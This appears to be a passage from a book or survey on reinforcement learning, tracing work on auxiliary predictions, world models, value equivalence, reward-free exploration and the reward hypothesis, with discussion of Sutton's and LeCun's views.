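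### How much an agent can learn from reward

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on one step in a hundred, on average, and 0 on the rest. Even if the agent can't predict these rewards, they carry only about 0.08 bits of information per step. If a program plays a thousand-move game and learns only at the end whether it won, that result gives it at most 1 bit. A small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels consists of 21,168 numbers. Similarities between neighbouring pixels reduce the information in the image, but it still holds far more than the reward.

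Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave this information argument its best-known form at a conference in 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning from human labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, roughly estimated how much information a learner gets from different signals. A reward gives a few bits for some samples, a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video gives millions. His slides also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who noted that the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but a life lasts only about $10^9$ seconds. Learning all those connections would require about 100,000 pieces of information per second,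 and only the senses supply that much.

Sutton quotes the remark about the cherry in his slides as a sign that the field is beginning to accept the importance of reward. When Patel asked him in 2025 how an agent could absorb enough information on the job, Sutton answered that we learn "from all the data". Patel's transcript shows that he meant mainly the transition model, which an agent learns from everything it senses. Reward is a small but crucial part of what that model predicts.

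LeCun and Sutton therefore agree that most learning should come from prediction. But counting bits doesn't show that the extra learning will help an agent get reward. LeCun warns in his slides that the millions of bits are "unreliable", and a television showing random pictures supplies many useless bits.

### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, ran the best-known test. They started with A3C, a standard agent of the time, whose network reads the screen, keeps a memory of earlier screens, and produces a policy and a value function. They then gave the same network three auxiliary tasks and called the result UNREAL:

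- **Pixel control.** The agent divides the middle of the screen into 400 cells and learns, for each cell, how to act so that its pixels change as much as possible.
- **Reward prediction.** From three successive frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The researchers picked the examples so that half of them contained a reward.
- **Value function replay.** The network practises its ordinary value predictions again on stored recent experience.

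Training reduces a weighted sum of the errors on all these tasks:

$E = E_{\text{base}} + k_1 \sum_{c} E_{\text{pixels}}(c) + k_2\, E_{\text{reward}} + k_3\, E_{\text{replay}}$

Here $E_{\text{base}}$ is the error that A3C already reduces, the sum over $c$ covers the 400 cells, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ set how much each extra task counts. In Horde's terms, each cell has a control demon whose cumulant is the change in its pixels. UNREAL's tasks share most of the network, whereas Horde's demons each had their own weights, so what one demon learned could not improve another's features.

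The sharing matters most when reward is rare. In a maze where the agent has never found a reward, its value function has no errors to learn from, as in the corridor without reward. But if the network predicts that the top left of the screen will change by 0.2 when the agent turns, and it changes by 0.5, the error of 0.3 adjusts the weights, including those in the layers that process the image. When the agent first reaches a reward, it may already have features that distinguish a wall from a doorway.

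The researchers compared UNREAL with A3C on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game. In the maze levels, an apple is worth 1 point and the goal is worth 10. Other levels involve collecting fruit or playing laser tag. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C, and its median across levels was 92%, compared with 45%. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score but its median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores must account for much of the mean.

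On three of the maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with simpler extra tasks. Reconstructing the screen sped up learning at first, but the final scores were worse than those of A3C with no extra task. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. Of the three tasks, reconstruction gives the network the most bits to learn from, so its poor result is evidence against the simplest version of the information argument. The researchers suspect that reconstruction made the network concentrate on irrelevant parts of the picture, since rewarding objects were rarely in view.

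UNREAL's overall gain is only partly evidence for learning beyond reward, because two of its three tasks are about reward. UNREAL also replays recent experience, which A3C does not do, so some of the improvement may come from reusing data. The more relevant result is that adding pixel control to the other tasks improved the agent further. But the agent never acts on its 400 pixel policies, which serve only to improve the features, so the experiment can't show whether the agent could use its knowledge about pixels to make a decision.

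### Agents that find their own questions

People had chosen UNREAL's extra tasks, just as they had chosen the questions for the robot. Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, had the agent find its own questions. They used two networks, named after the question and answer networks of Sutton and Tanner. The answer network makes predictions from past observations. The question network uses the observations that came next to calculate the cumulants that the answer network should have predicted. In the Atari experiments, it also sets how far ahead each prediction extends.

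To improve the questions, the agent first updates its main network several times, usually ten, while learning to answer the current ones. It then calculates how a small change to each question would have affected its performance on the main task during those updates:

$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha\,\nabla_\eta \sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}^{RL}(\theta_k)$

Here $\eta$ stands for the weights that define the questions, $\theta_k$ for the agent's other weights after the $k$-th update, $L$ for the number of updates, and $\mathcal{L}^{RL}$ for the error on the main task. By this standard, a question is good if its answers help the agent learn the main task. It was essential to look ahead over several updates, because with only one or two the agent learned no meaningful policy in a small test world.

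In their strictest test, the researchers prevented the main task from changing the features directly, so the agent had to build them entirely by answering its questions. It still learned the best possible policy in a four-room world where it had to collect two objects in the right order. It did notably worse with random questions, or with reward prediction as the only extra task. In three Atari games it reached scores comparable to those of IMPALA, a strong agent trained on reward, but it learned almost nothing with pixel control or the other hand-designed tasks.

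This is cleaner evidence than UNREAL's that predictions alone can produce good features. Reward still influences the features indirectly, because the agent keeps the questions that help it earn reward. Agents that trained their features directly on the main task learned faster.

When Veeriah and colleagues let both the main task and the questions shape the features, the results across 57 Atari games were mixed. They looked closely at the ten games where pixel control had helped most. Compared with IMPALA, the discovered questions brought large gains in six of them, small gains in two and losses in two. No extra task beat IMPALA in every game.

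Choosing questions carefully may also matter more in some settings than in others. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method from 2021 in which an agent predicts random features of what it will see after random actions. The agent can learn useful features from these predictions even when the main task has no influence on those features, which is a better result for random questions than Veeriah and colleagues obtained.

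Later experiments suggest that extra predictions help most when the agent can learn too little from reward. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) tested an agent that also predicts what its internal description of its situation will be at the next step. The extra prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the extra task preserves information when reward is uninformative, but interferes with learning when reward alone is enough.

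*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests extra predictions in small puzzles where the agent has to keep track of a hidden state. In the easiest puzzles, such as keeping track of odd and even, reward alone was enough, and an extra prediction task either made no difference or lowered the score. In a harder puzzle, the researchers added a signal that revealed the state on a tenth of the steps. The agent's reward was 0.90 when it only saw the signal and 0.93 when it also had to predict it. Predicting the signal helped more in situations unlike those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

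### Predicting the wrong observations

By 2026 much of this research had moved to language models that act as agents. Developers usually reward these agents for completing a task but do not train them to predict the results of their actions. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to predict the text that the environment sends back after each action. This text is already in the data, so the added training requires no extra interaction.

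Much of that text is noise, such as product numbers in an online shop. The usual training error pushes hardest on these words. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.01, it pushes with a strength of 0.99. Lu and colleagues replaced it with an error whose push is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 here, so words the model can't predict have little effect on its training. They also reduce the weight of the prediction task as the agent succeeds more often, to 0.3 at a 70% success rate.

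Lu and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. A small model succeeded 70.0% of the time when trained on reward alone and 77.9% of the time with the extra predictions. The extra predictions helped less when the success rate was already high. For a larger model with a better reinforcement learning method, they raised it from 90.8% to 91.8%.

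It is tempting to conclude that the agents act better because they know more about their world. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that explanation directly, with the most informative design of these recent studies. They took a model with 7 billion weights and gave it reward only for predicting the next observation, never for completing a task. For one version of the model, they replaced the correct observations with real ones from other moments, so it learned to predict the wrong things. Another version got its reward by coin flip. All of them then attempted tasks in ALFWorld:

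| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model's predictions worse but kept about nine tenths of the gain in single-attempt success, and training on coin flips kept nearly three quarters. When the researchers stopped giving the agents a list of permitted actions, the model trained on correct observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, while each of the other two succeeded in more than 14%.

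Before any of this training, the model failed to carry out a valid action on 63% of its steps and often got stuck in loops. All three kinds of training greatly reduced both problems and led the model to consider more alternatives before acting. In one run, an agent trained on mismatched observations stood at an open microwave with an apple in its hand. It reasoned, wrongly, that it couldn't heat the apple there because the apple wasn't inside. It considered using the stove, but tried the microwave just in case and completed the task.

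So a gain after prediction training is weak evidence that an agent uses what it has learned to predict. This result comes from one fairly weak model. It does not directly explain the gains of Lu and colleagues, whose comparison agents had already learned from reward and so had the benefit of further training. But the same control would be just as useful there and in the older experiments. For example, an agent like UNREAL could train on the pixel changes from some other moment, which would separate the effect of knowing what its actions do from the other effects of an extra task.

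### Accurate but useless predictions

Low error isn't enough to tell whether a prediction is good for informing decisions. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) shows how the effects of a bad choice can spread to later predictions.

They recreated the beginning of Ring's thought experiment in Minecraft. An agent in a walled pen predicts whether it would touch something if it reached out. One learner bases its prediction on 100 pixels from the agent's view. The other has a single feature that never changes, so it is in effect blind. It can only raise its estimate while the agent is touching a wall and lower it afterwards. It therefore predicts a wall only when the agent is already touching one, which the touch sensor detects anyway.

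The researchers compared the two learners by the internal error measure that White had used for the robot with a thousand policies. Over 250,000 steps, the blind learner had the lower error. They then used each learner's output as the target for two further predictions, of what the agent would touch after turning left or right. The predictions built on the blind learner were badly wrong about the walls, but their measured error grew at about the same rate as the error of the good ones. An agent that relied on this measure would have kept the useless prediction and had little warning that the predictions it built on it were wrong.

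As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose checking whether a prediction's features are relevant to it. This would identify the blind learner, but it would not show whether the agent needs to know about walls. Two methods for language agents choose predictions by how useful they are for making decisions. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains an agent to predict the parts of an observation that its next responses draw on. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has the agent write down what it understands and what it is unsure of, then builds training targets from what it wrote. The paper reports that this consistently works better than predicting the next observation.

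Like the method of Veeriah and colleagues, both favour predictions that help with the agent's current task. That makes sense if the task is fixed, but Sutton wanted knowledge that an agent could also use for new goals. For this reason, agents in his later OaK design set their own subtasks.

### One set of predictions for many rewards

Successor features offer a way to reuse predictions when the goal changes. They extend Dayan's successor representation, which predicts future visits to each place, to features of places. Suppose that in each situation the agent observes a list of features $\phi$, and that its reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = w \cdot \phi$. For a given policy, the agent learns to predict the discounted sum of each feature:

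$\psi = \mathbb{E}[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots]$

Each entry of $\psi$ is a general value function with one feature as its cumulant. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \psi$, because adding up the rewards gives the same result as adding up each feature and then weighting the totals.

Imagine a delivery robot at a crossing. If it goes right, it reaches a charger after one step. If it goes left, it picks up a parcel after one step and reaches another charger after five. A run ends at either charger, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot has learned these predictions:

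| Policy | Charger | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 1 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 |

If charging is worth 1 and parcels are worth nothing, going left has a value of 0.66 and going right has a value of 1, so the robot goes right. If someone then makes parcels worth 0.5, the value of going left rises to 0.66 + 0.5 = 1.16, and the robot goes left without having learned anything new about the building.

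The robot can do even better if it compares the policies again at every step. Once it has the parcel, the charger on the left is four steps away and the one on the right only two. The predictions for charging are now 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.9, so the robot turns back. The complete route is worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, more than either original policy. André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this way of combining policies in 2016.

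The method depends on the right features. If charging counts only while the robot is carrying a parcel, no weights on these two features can express the reward. In 2021 Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier developed a method that learns the features too. Without any reward, one network learns to describe each situation by a short list of numbers, and another learns to predict where each policy in a family would lead. When someone supplies a reward, the agent averages the descriptions of a sample of situations, weighting each by its reward. It uses this average to select a policy from the family. Researchers call such agents zero-shot because they attempt a new task without further training.

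In 2024 researchers at Meta used a version of this method in Meta Motivo, an agent that controls a simulated human body. It learned from its own practice and from recordings of human movement, and can then attempt to earn a new reward, reach a given pose or follow a given motion. These agents provide better evidence of usable knowledge than UNREAL does, because they use their predictions to choose actions. They still depend on what their features capture and on what they have experienced. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents theorems on when an agent must have a predictive model to do well across many goals.

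### Do language models predict the world?

Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train them with reward, such as for solving problems whose answers a program can check. This training resembles LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction is the bulk of the cake and reward is the cherry.

Prediction can also make reward more informative. If a model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts, learning whether it succeeded provides about 0.00002 bits per attempt on average. If training on text has raised its success rate to one in ten, learning the result provides 0.47 bits, over 20,000 times as much. Patel made a similar argument to Sutton in 2025, suggesting that imitating text gives models a reasonable way to approach problems, so that they get some answers right and can then learn from experience.

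Sutton doesn't accept that text prediction gives a model knowledge to start from. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not "what will happen". He sees the next word as the model's own action, and thinks a world model would have to predict how the world responds to that action. He added that these models are not surprised by anything in a substantive sense, because an unexpected response does not change them.

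Patel replied that you can ask a model what a user is likely to answer. He also described models that start on a mathematical problem, identify their approach as wrong and try another. In his view, predicting the next word and adjusting to the error is the kind of learning from surprise that Sutton says is missing.

They are partly talking about different stages. During training on text, every error changes the model's weights, including errors about how one person replies to another. After training, developers normally freeze the weights, so an unexpected answer can affect what the model does in the rest of the conversation but makes no lasting change to the network. Sutton is right about this second stage. He also claims that learning from text gives no ability to predict what will happen, but the results of Che and colleagues count against that. Before they trained it further, their model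 correctly predicted the outcome of an action 46% of the time in ALFWorld and 37% of the time in a simulation of science experiments, as judged by another language model. These scores are modest, the worlds are made of text, and some outcomes may be easy to guess, but the model was still predicting the consequences of actions.

The design of a language model allows it to learn predictions from its own actions. Lu and colleagues trained the same network to act and to predict what the environment would return, and corrected it using what actually happened. This is very close to what Sutton asks for, although their agents stop learning once training ends.

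Patel also pointed out that these models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that a model trained with reward on such problems does have a goal, which is to get them right.

Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but answered that mathematics is more like planning, since a machine can work out the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. His slides also exclude mathematics from world knowledge, because it is true in any world. By that definition, success at the Olympiad does not show whether a language model can predict the world. But it does count against his view in the interview that language models start "in the wrong place" because they have no goal, since models that started from human writing still learned to solve new and very difficult problems.

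Sutton's strongest remaining objection is that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to keep learning after training. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and Sutton thinks an agent should store that kind of learning in its weights. Patel agrees that agents will need to learn continually, but sees no reason why they couldn't start as language models. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake. He expects it to fail because, in his reading of the field's history, researchers who start there become attached to it and lose to those whose systems learn from experience.

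## Theorems on which predictions an agent needs, from 2020

The experiments with extra predictions didn't make clear which predictions an agent should learn, since the same kind of prediction could help in one game and hurt in another. Several groups have tried to answer part of this question with proofs. If an agent has a fixed reward and limited memory, predicting anything that doesn't affect that reward seems wasteful. But if its tasks may change, it can't know in advance which predictions it will need, so it has reason to predict broadly.

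### Value equivalence

An agent usually learns a transition model by making its predictions of the next situation as accurate as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this is a poor use of a small model if the agent only wants to calculate values with it. For a policy $\pi$, the calculation starts from a guess $v$ about the value of each situation and improves it by looking one step ahead:

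$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,]$

This is the better-informed guess from temporal-difference learning, except that the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next situation $S'$, and the agent averages over all possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$ if they produce the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

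Suppose a robot that goes through a door ends up in a red room half the time and a blue room the other half. Both rooms have a value of 10, going through the door brings no reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A correct model values going through the door at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9. A second model always predicts the red room and gets the same value, 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second model is wrong about the room half the time, but it is just as good for planning. If the value of the blue room then drops to 0, the correct value becomes 4.5, but the second model still gives 9.

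Each additional function therefore rules out some models. In a world with 100 situations and 4 actions, a transition model has 99 free probabilities for each of the 400 combinations of situation and action, since the hundredth follows from the rest. That makes 39,600 free numbers in total. Grimm and colleagues proved an upper bound on how many remain free. If the planner considers all four actions, each new function lowers the bound by 400, unless it is a weighted sum of earlier ones. After 100 such functions, only the true model is left. Even a single reward involves several functions, since the agent's value function changes as its policy improves.

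They also tested the idea in small tasks, such as a maze of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, with limits on the size of the model. Policies planned with value-equivalent models generally did better than those planned with models trained for accuracy. In the maze, the advantage was greatest when the model was smallest.

### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is older than the theory. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, a DeepMind program whose model has three parts:

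$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes any hidden state and predicts which action to prefer and its value. MuZero chooses a move by using these functions to try out many sequences of actions, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

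In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs its model forward for five steps, using the actions that it actually took. It then corrects three kinds of error:

$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\,\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right]$

The predicted reward $r^k$ should match the observed reward $u$, the predicted value $v^k$ should match the return $z$ from that point on, and the predicted policy $p^k$ should match the policy $\pi$ that the search recommended. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small.) Training never compares the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the model doesn't need to keep information that doesn't help with these three predictions.

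MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn their effects. On 57 Atari games, a version designed to learn from less data reached a median of 731% of the human score. The best earlier agent without a model reached 431% from the same amount of experience. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

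Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero's training as a form of value equivalence. Of the systems they compare, only MuZero covers both many policies and many functions, and they suggest this may explain its stronger results.

The drawback appears when the goal changes. A person who knows chess can start playing a variant in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, because the moves are the same. MuZero's training does not guarantee that its hidden states contain what the variant requires, so it might have to learn from many new games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up to the theory, presents it as an advantage that such models can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task, but this is an advantage only while the task stays the same.

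### Exploring before there is a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no task yet. The world has $S$ situations and $A$ actions, and each run lasts $H$ steps. In the exploration phase, the agent acts and records what happens but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Without acting further, it must use its records to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The guarantee must hold for every such reward function.

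Their method has the agent make up rewards for itself. For each situation and time step, it temporarily counts being there at that moment as worth 1 and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find ways of getting there, much like one of Horde's control demons. It then follows the resulting policies at random, estimates the transition probabilities from what it sees, and plans with these estimates once it has a reward. With high probability, this works for any number of rewards after roughly

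$K \approx \dfrac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$

runs, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small. Getting twice as close to the best policy takes about four times as many runs.

Jin and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ runs. An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. Preparing for any reward thus takes about $S$ times as much experience, or a hundred times as much in a world with 100 situations. Leaving aside the differences in $H$, an agent in that world needs less experience overall if it prepares this way than if it learns more than about a hundred separate tasks from scratch.

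The example of the robot at the door helps explain the extra factor. For one known value function, the robot needs only a single number, the average value of what lies behind the door. If any reward is possible, it needs the probability that each room is behind the door.

The method ignores situations that even the best policy for reaching them would reach only, say, once in a million runs. With rewards capped at 1 per step, such a situation hardly affects the expected total. It could still matter in practice if it were a disaster that outweighed millions of ordinary steps. To fit the disaster into the range from 0 to 1, we would have to shrink all the ordinary rewards and $\epsilon$ with them, which would make the number of runs enormous.

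A robot with a camera also has too many possible situations to count. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes each situation and action by $d$ features and has the agent reward itself for visiting places where it is uncertain. The number of runs then grows as $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$, regardless of the number of situations. The guarantee holds only if weighted sums of the features describe the world correctly, and successor features have a similar limitation.

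*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) comes closest to Sutton's aims. Its algorithm explores to reduce the error in its value estimates for any policy under any reward function. In Horde's terms, the goal is to estimate every general value function well at once.

### What a general agent must know

All of this concerns what an agent should learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started from an agent that already performs well and proved what it must have learned. By a world model they mean a transition model for single steps. They assume the following:

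- The world has a finite number of situations, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- People can give it goals made of up to $n$ steps in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
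- For every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

One example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. To do well, it has to judge which is more likely to work, and its choice reveals something about that judgement.

Their proof uses specially designed choices of this sort. Suppose we want to know how likely a sticky door is to open when the robot pushes it, and the true probability is 0.3. We let the robot press a green or a red button and then have it push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a competent robot presses red. When $r$ is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it presses green. We can tell from this switch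 that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. We only need to see which button the robot presses for each $r$.

Asking similar questions about every situation, action and outcome yields a complete transition model. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

Suppose an outcome has probability 0.3, and an agent's success rate on goals of 50 steps is at least 90% of the best possible. The agent's choices then determine that probability to within about 0.10. If it can handle 200 steps, its choices determine the probability to within 0.05. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would need to handle about 420 steps to guarantee accuracy to within 0.10. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge of the probability, even if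 it often fails.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their agents broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The full procedure would be hard to apply to a larger world, because even this one has 2,000 combinations of situation, action and outcome, and each needs its own series of questions.

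### Limits of the theorem

Agents that only look one step ahead don't need a world model. Suppose a robot only has goals that it must achieve with its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, since it would make the same choice whether the best action worked 90% of the time or 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at such goals.

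The agent could also act as if a rare event never happened and still meet every assumption of the theorem. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error bound for 50 steps is about 0.007, which is larger than the probability itself. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

The agent also doesn't have to know what causes what within a single step. If a room warms up and its thermometer rises in the same step, the agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know which causes the other if someone broke the thermometer, but that would change the world, and the theorem covers only changes of goal.

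In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) raise a more basic objection to the choice of goals. They find these goals unnatural and point out that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This makes the conclusion less surprising, because a robot that always bets correctly on how often a door will open must know something about the door. The theorem's contribution is to show that any agent able to follow long instructions with alternatives would have to handle such bets.

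Harwood and colleagues instead asked how much we learn about a world from the best policy for a single reward. If all possible worlds are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of situations and $m$ the number of actions. With 100 situations and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, or 2 bits per situation to identify the best action. The full transition model has 39,600 free numbers. The result is the same for any reward that isn't equal everywhere, and learning the best policy for a second reward could add at most another 200 bits. This shows how little an agent needs to know about the world to do one task, although the result applies only to optimal agents that see everything and have no memory.

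### Random choices and hidden situations

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplified the required goals. In the example of the door, we can ask whether the robot would rather bet on the door opening once or on it staying shut three times in a row. The chances are 0.30 and 0.34, so it bets on the door staying shut. If the door has to stay shut four times instead, the chance falls to 0.24 and the robot bets on it opening. These two answers are enough to place the probability of the door opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

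Cifuentes also allowed agents to choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin at every choice and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

The theorem also extends to agents that can't see exactly where they are. Oddly, it holds even in a world where every situation looks the same. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can make its bet and then move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without ever noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if delays were penalized. But if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere doesn't need to know the hidden world. Sutton ties knowledge to the agent's own sensations, so goals about observations are the ones that matter for his argument.

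*What Capable Agents Must Know* deals with such goals directly, using the tests from predictive state representations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce certain observations, and it needs to do well only on average. Suppose two corridors look identical, but driving forward leads to a charger 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way in both, so it does as well as possible in one corridor but wins only a ninth as often as it could in the other. An agent that bets well in both must therefore remember how it got there.

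A simple bet shows only whether the agent treats an outcome as more likely than not, so it can't distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. To recover the probability itself, the paper has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with known odds. The paper calls necessity "task-relative" because none of this requires an agent to know about differences that its goals never test.

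### The breadth of the goals

An agent that is good at a limited range of things should need only a limited model. Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens, Orseau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for options in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They consider only options that reliably do what the agent intends, such as picking up a block that has nothing on top of it. If the agent can carry out long plans made of these options, its policy must contain a model of what they do, but it need not model anything else.

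Planning with a partial model also takes much less computation. If only one sequence of five options solves a task, an agent trying sequences at random needs 100,000 attempts on average with ten options to choose from, but 243 with three. If those three leave out an option the task requires, the agent never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues give the omitted options a small chance of selection.

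The researchers tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks together, with a language model predicting the result of each move. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 when the search considered only moves that the language model classified as feasible, and −0.84 when it considered all moves. These averages come from just four runs, and the researchers had specified in the prompt which blocks the arm could move. The experiment supports using partial models in planning, but it doesn't test the theorem.

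*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the work of Richens and colleagues as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. The theorem only partly supports this. It implies that a sufficiently general agent will contain a world model however it was trained, so it can't show that separate training in prediction is the best way to produce one.

The knowledge an agent needs thus depends on the range of goals it has to meet. With one reward, many wrong models are as good as the true one. As the possible rewards multiply, fewer wrong models will do and the agent needs more experience. An agent that can meet every long goal in its world must have a model of that world. This supports Sutton's case for broad predictive knowledge, but only for agents with broad goals. The Iowa rats needed to know about both arms of the maze because they could be either hungry or thirsty.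 A rat that was only ever hungry could have managed by knowing just the way to the food. The same is largely true of an agent with one fixed reward, unless the route to that reward keeps changing or the agent sets itself other goals along the way.

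## The dispute over whether one reward can express every goal, from 2020

The theorems about world models concern what an agent must know to meet goals that have already been chosen. Sutton's reward hypothesis is about the goals themselves. He proposed it in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well understood as an attempt to maximize the expected total of a single numerical reward that the agent receives. If that is right, a designer needs only a reward to tell an agent what to pursue, however much the agent must learn to achieve it.

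### "Reward is enough"

Sutton and three co-authors proposed in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as ways of maximizing reward. Their hypothesis is about which abilities an agent would develop while pursuing any one goal. They warn readers not to confuse it with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal.

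One of Silver and colleagues' examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It needs perception, memory and social intelligence, but not a separate goal for each. Silver and colleagues expect that many other rewards in the same forest would lead to similar abilities. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

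They apply the same argument to knowledge. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might face polar bears or lions, ice or mud. Nobody could know everything that every possible life would require, so a person has to learn what their own life demands in order to do well.

A critique in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is too vague to mean much and that its supporters repeat it without specific evidence. The claim is also hard to test. If a reward-maximizing agent never develops language, for example, a defender can always blame a simple environment or a weak learning method. Silver and colleagues present their view as a conjecture and do not guarantee how quickly any ability would appear. AlphaZero supports the conjecture only for board games.

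Despite its title, *Reward is enough* is mostly compatible with Sutton's 2011 lecture "Beyond Reward", because it describes the problem an agent has to solve and leaves the method open. It allows for indirect methods such as predicting values, learning a model and planning, and it counts predictions of future observations as knowledge. Sutton's slides for one talk include both ideas. He uses the reward-is-enough hypothesis to explain how to formulate goals, and calls general value functions and models of options the cutting edge of predictive knowledge. For example, a squirrel may need to know where the nuts are in order to get reward, but prediction lets it learn this from much richer data than its hunger.

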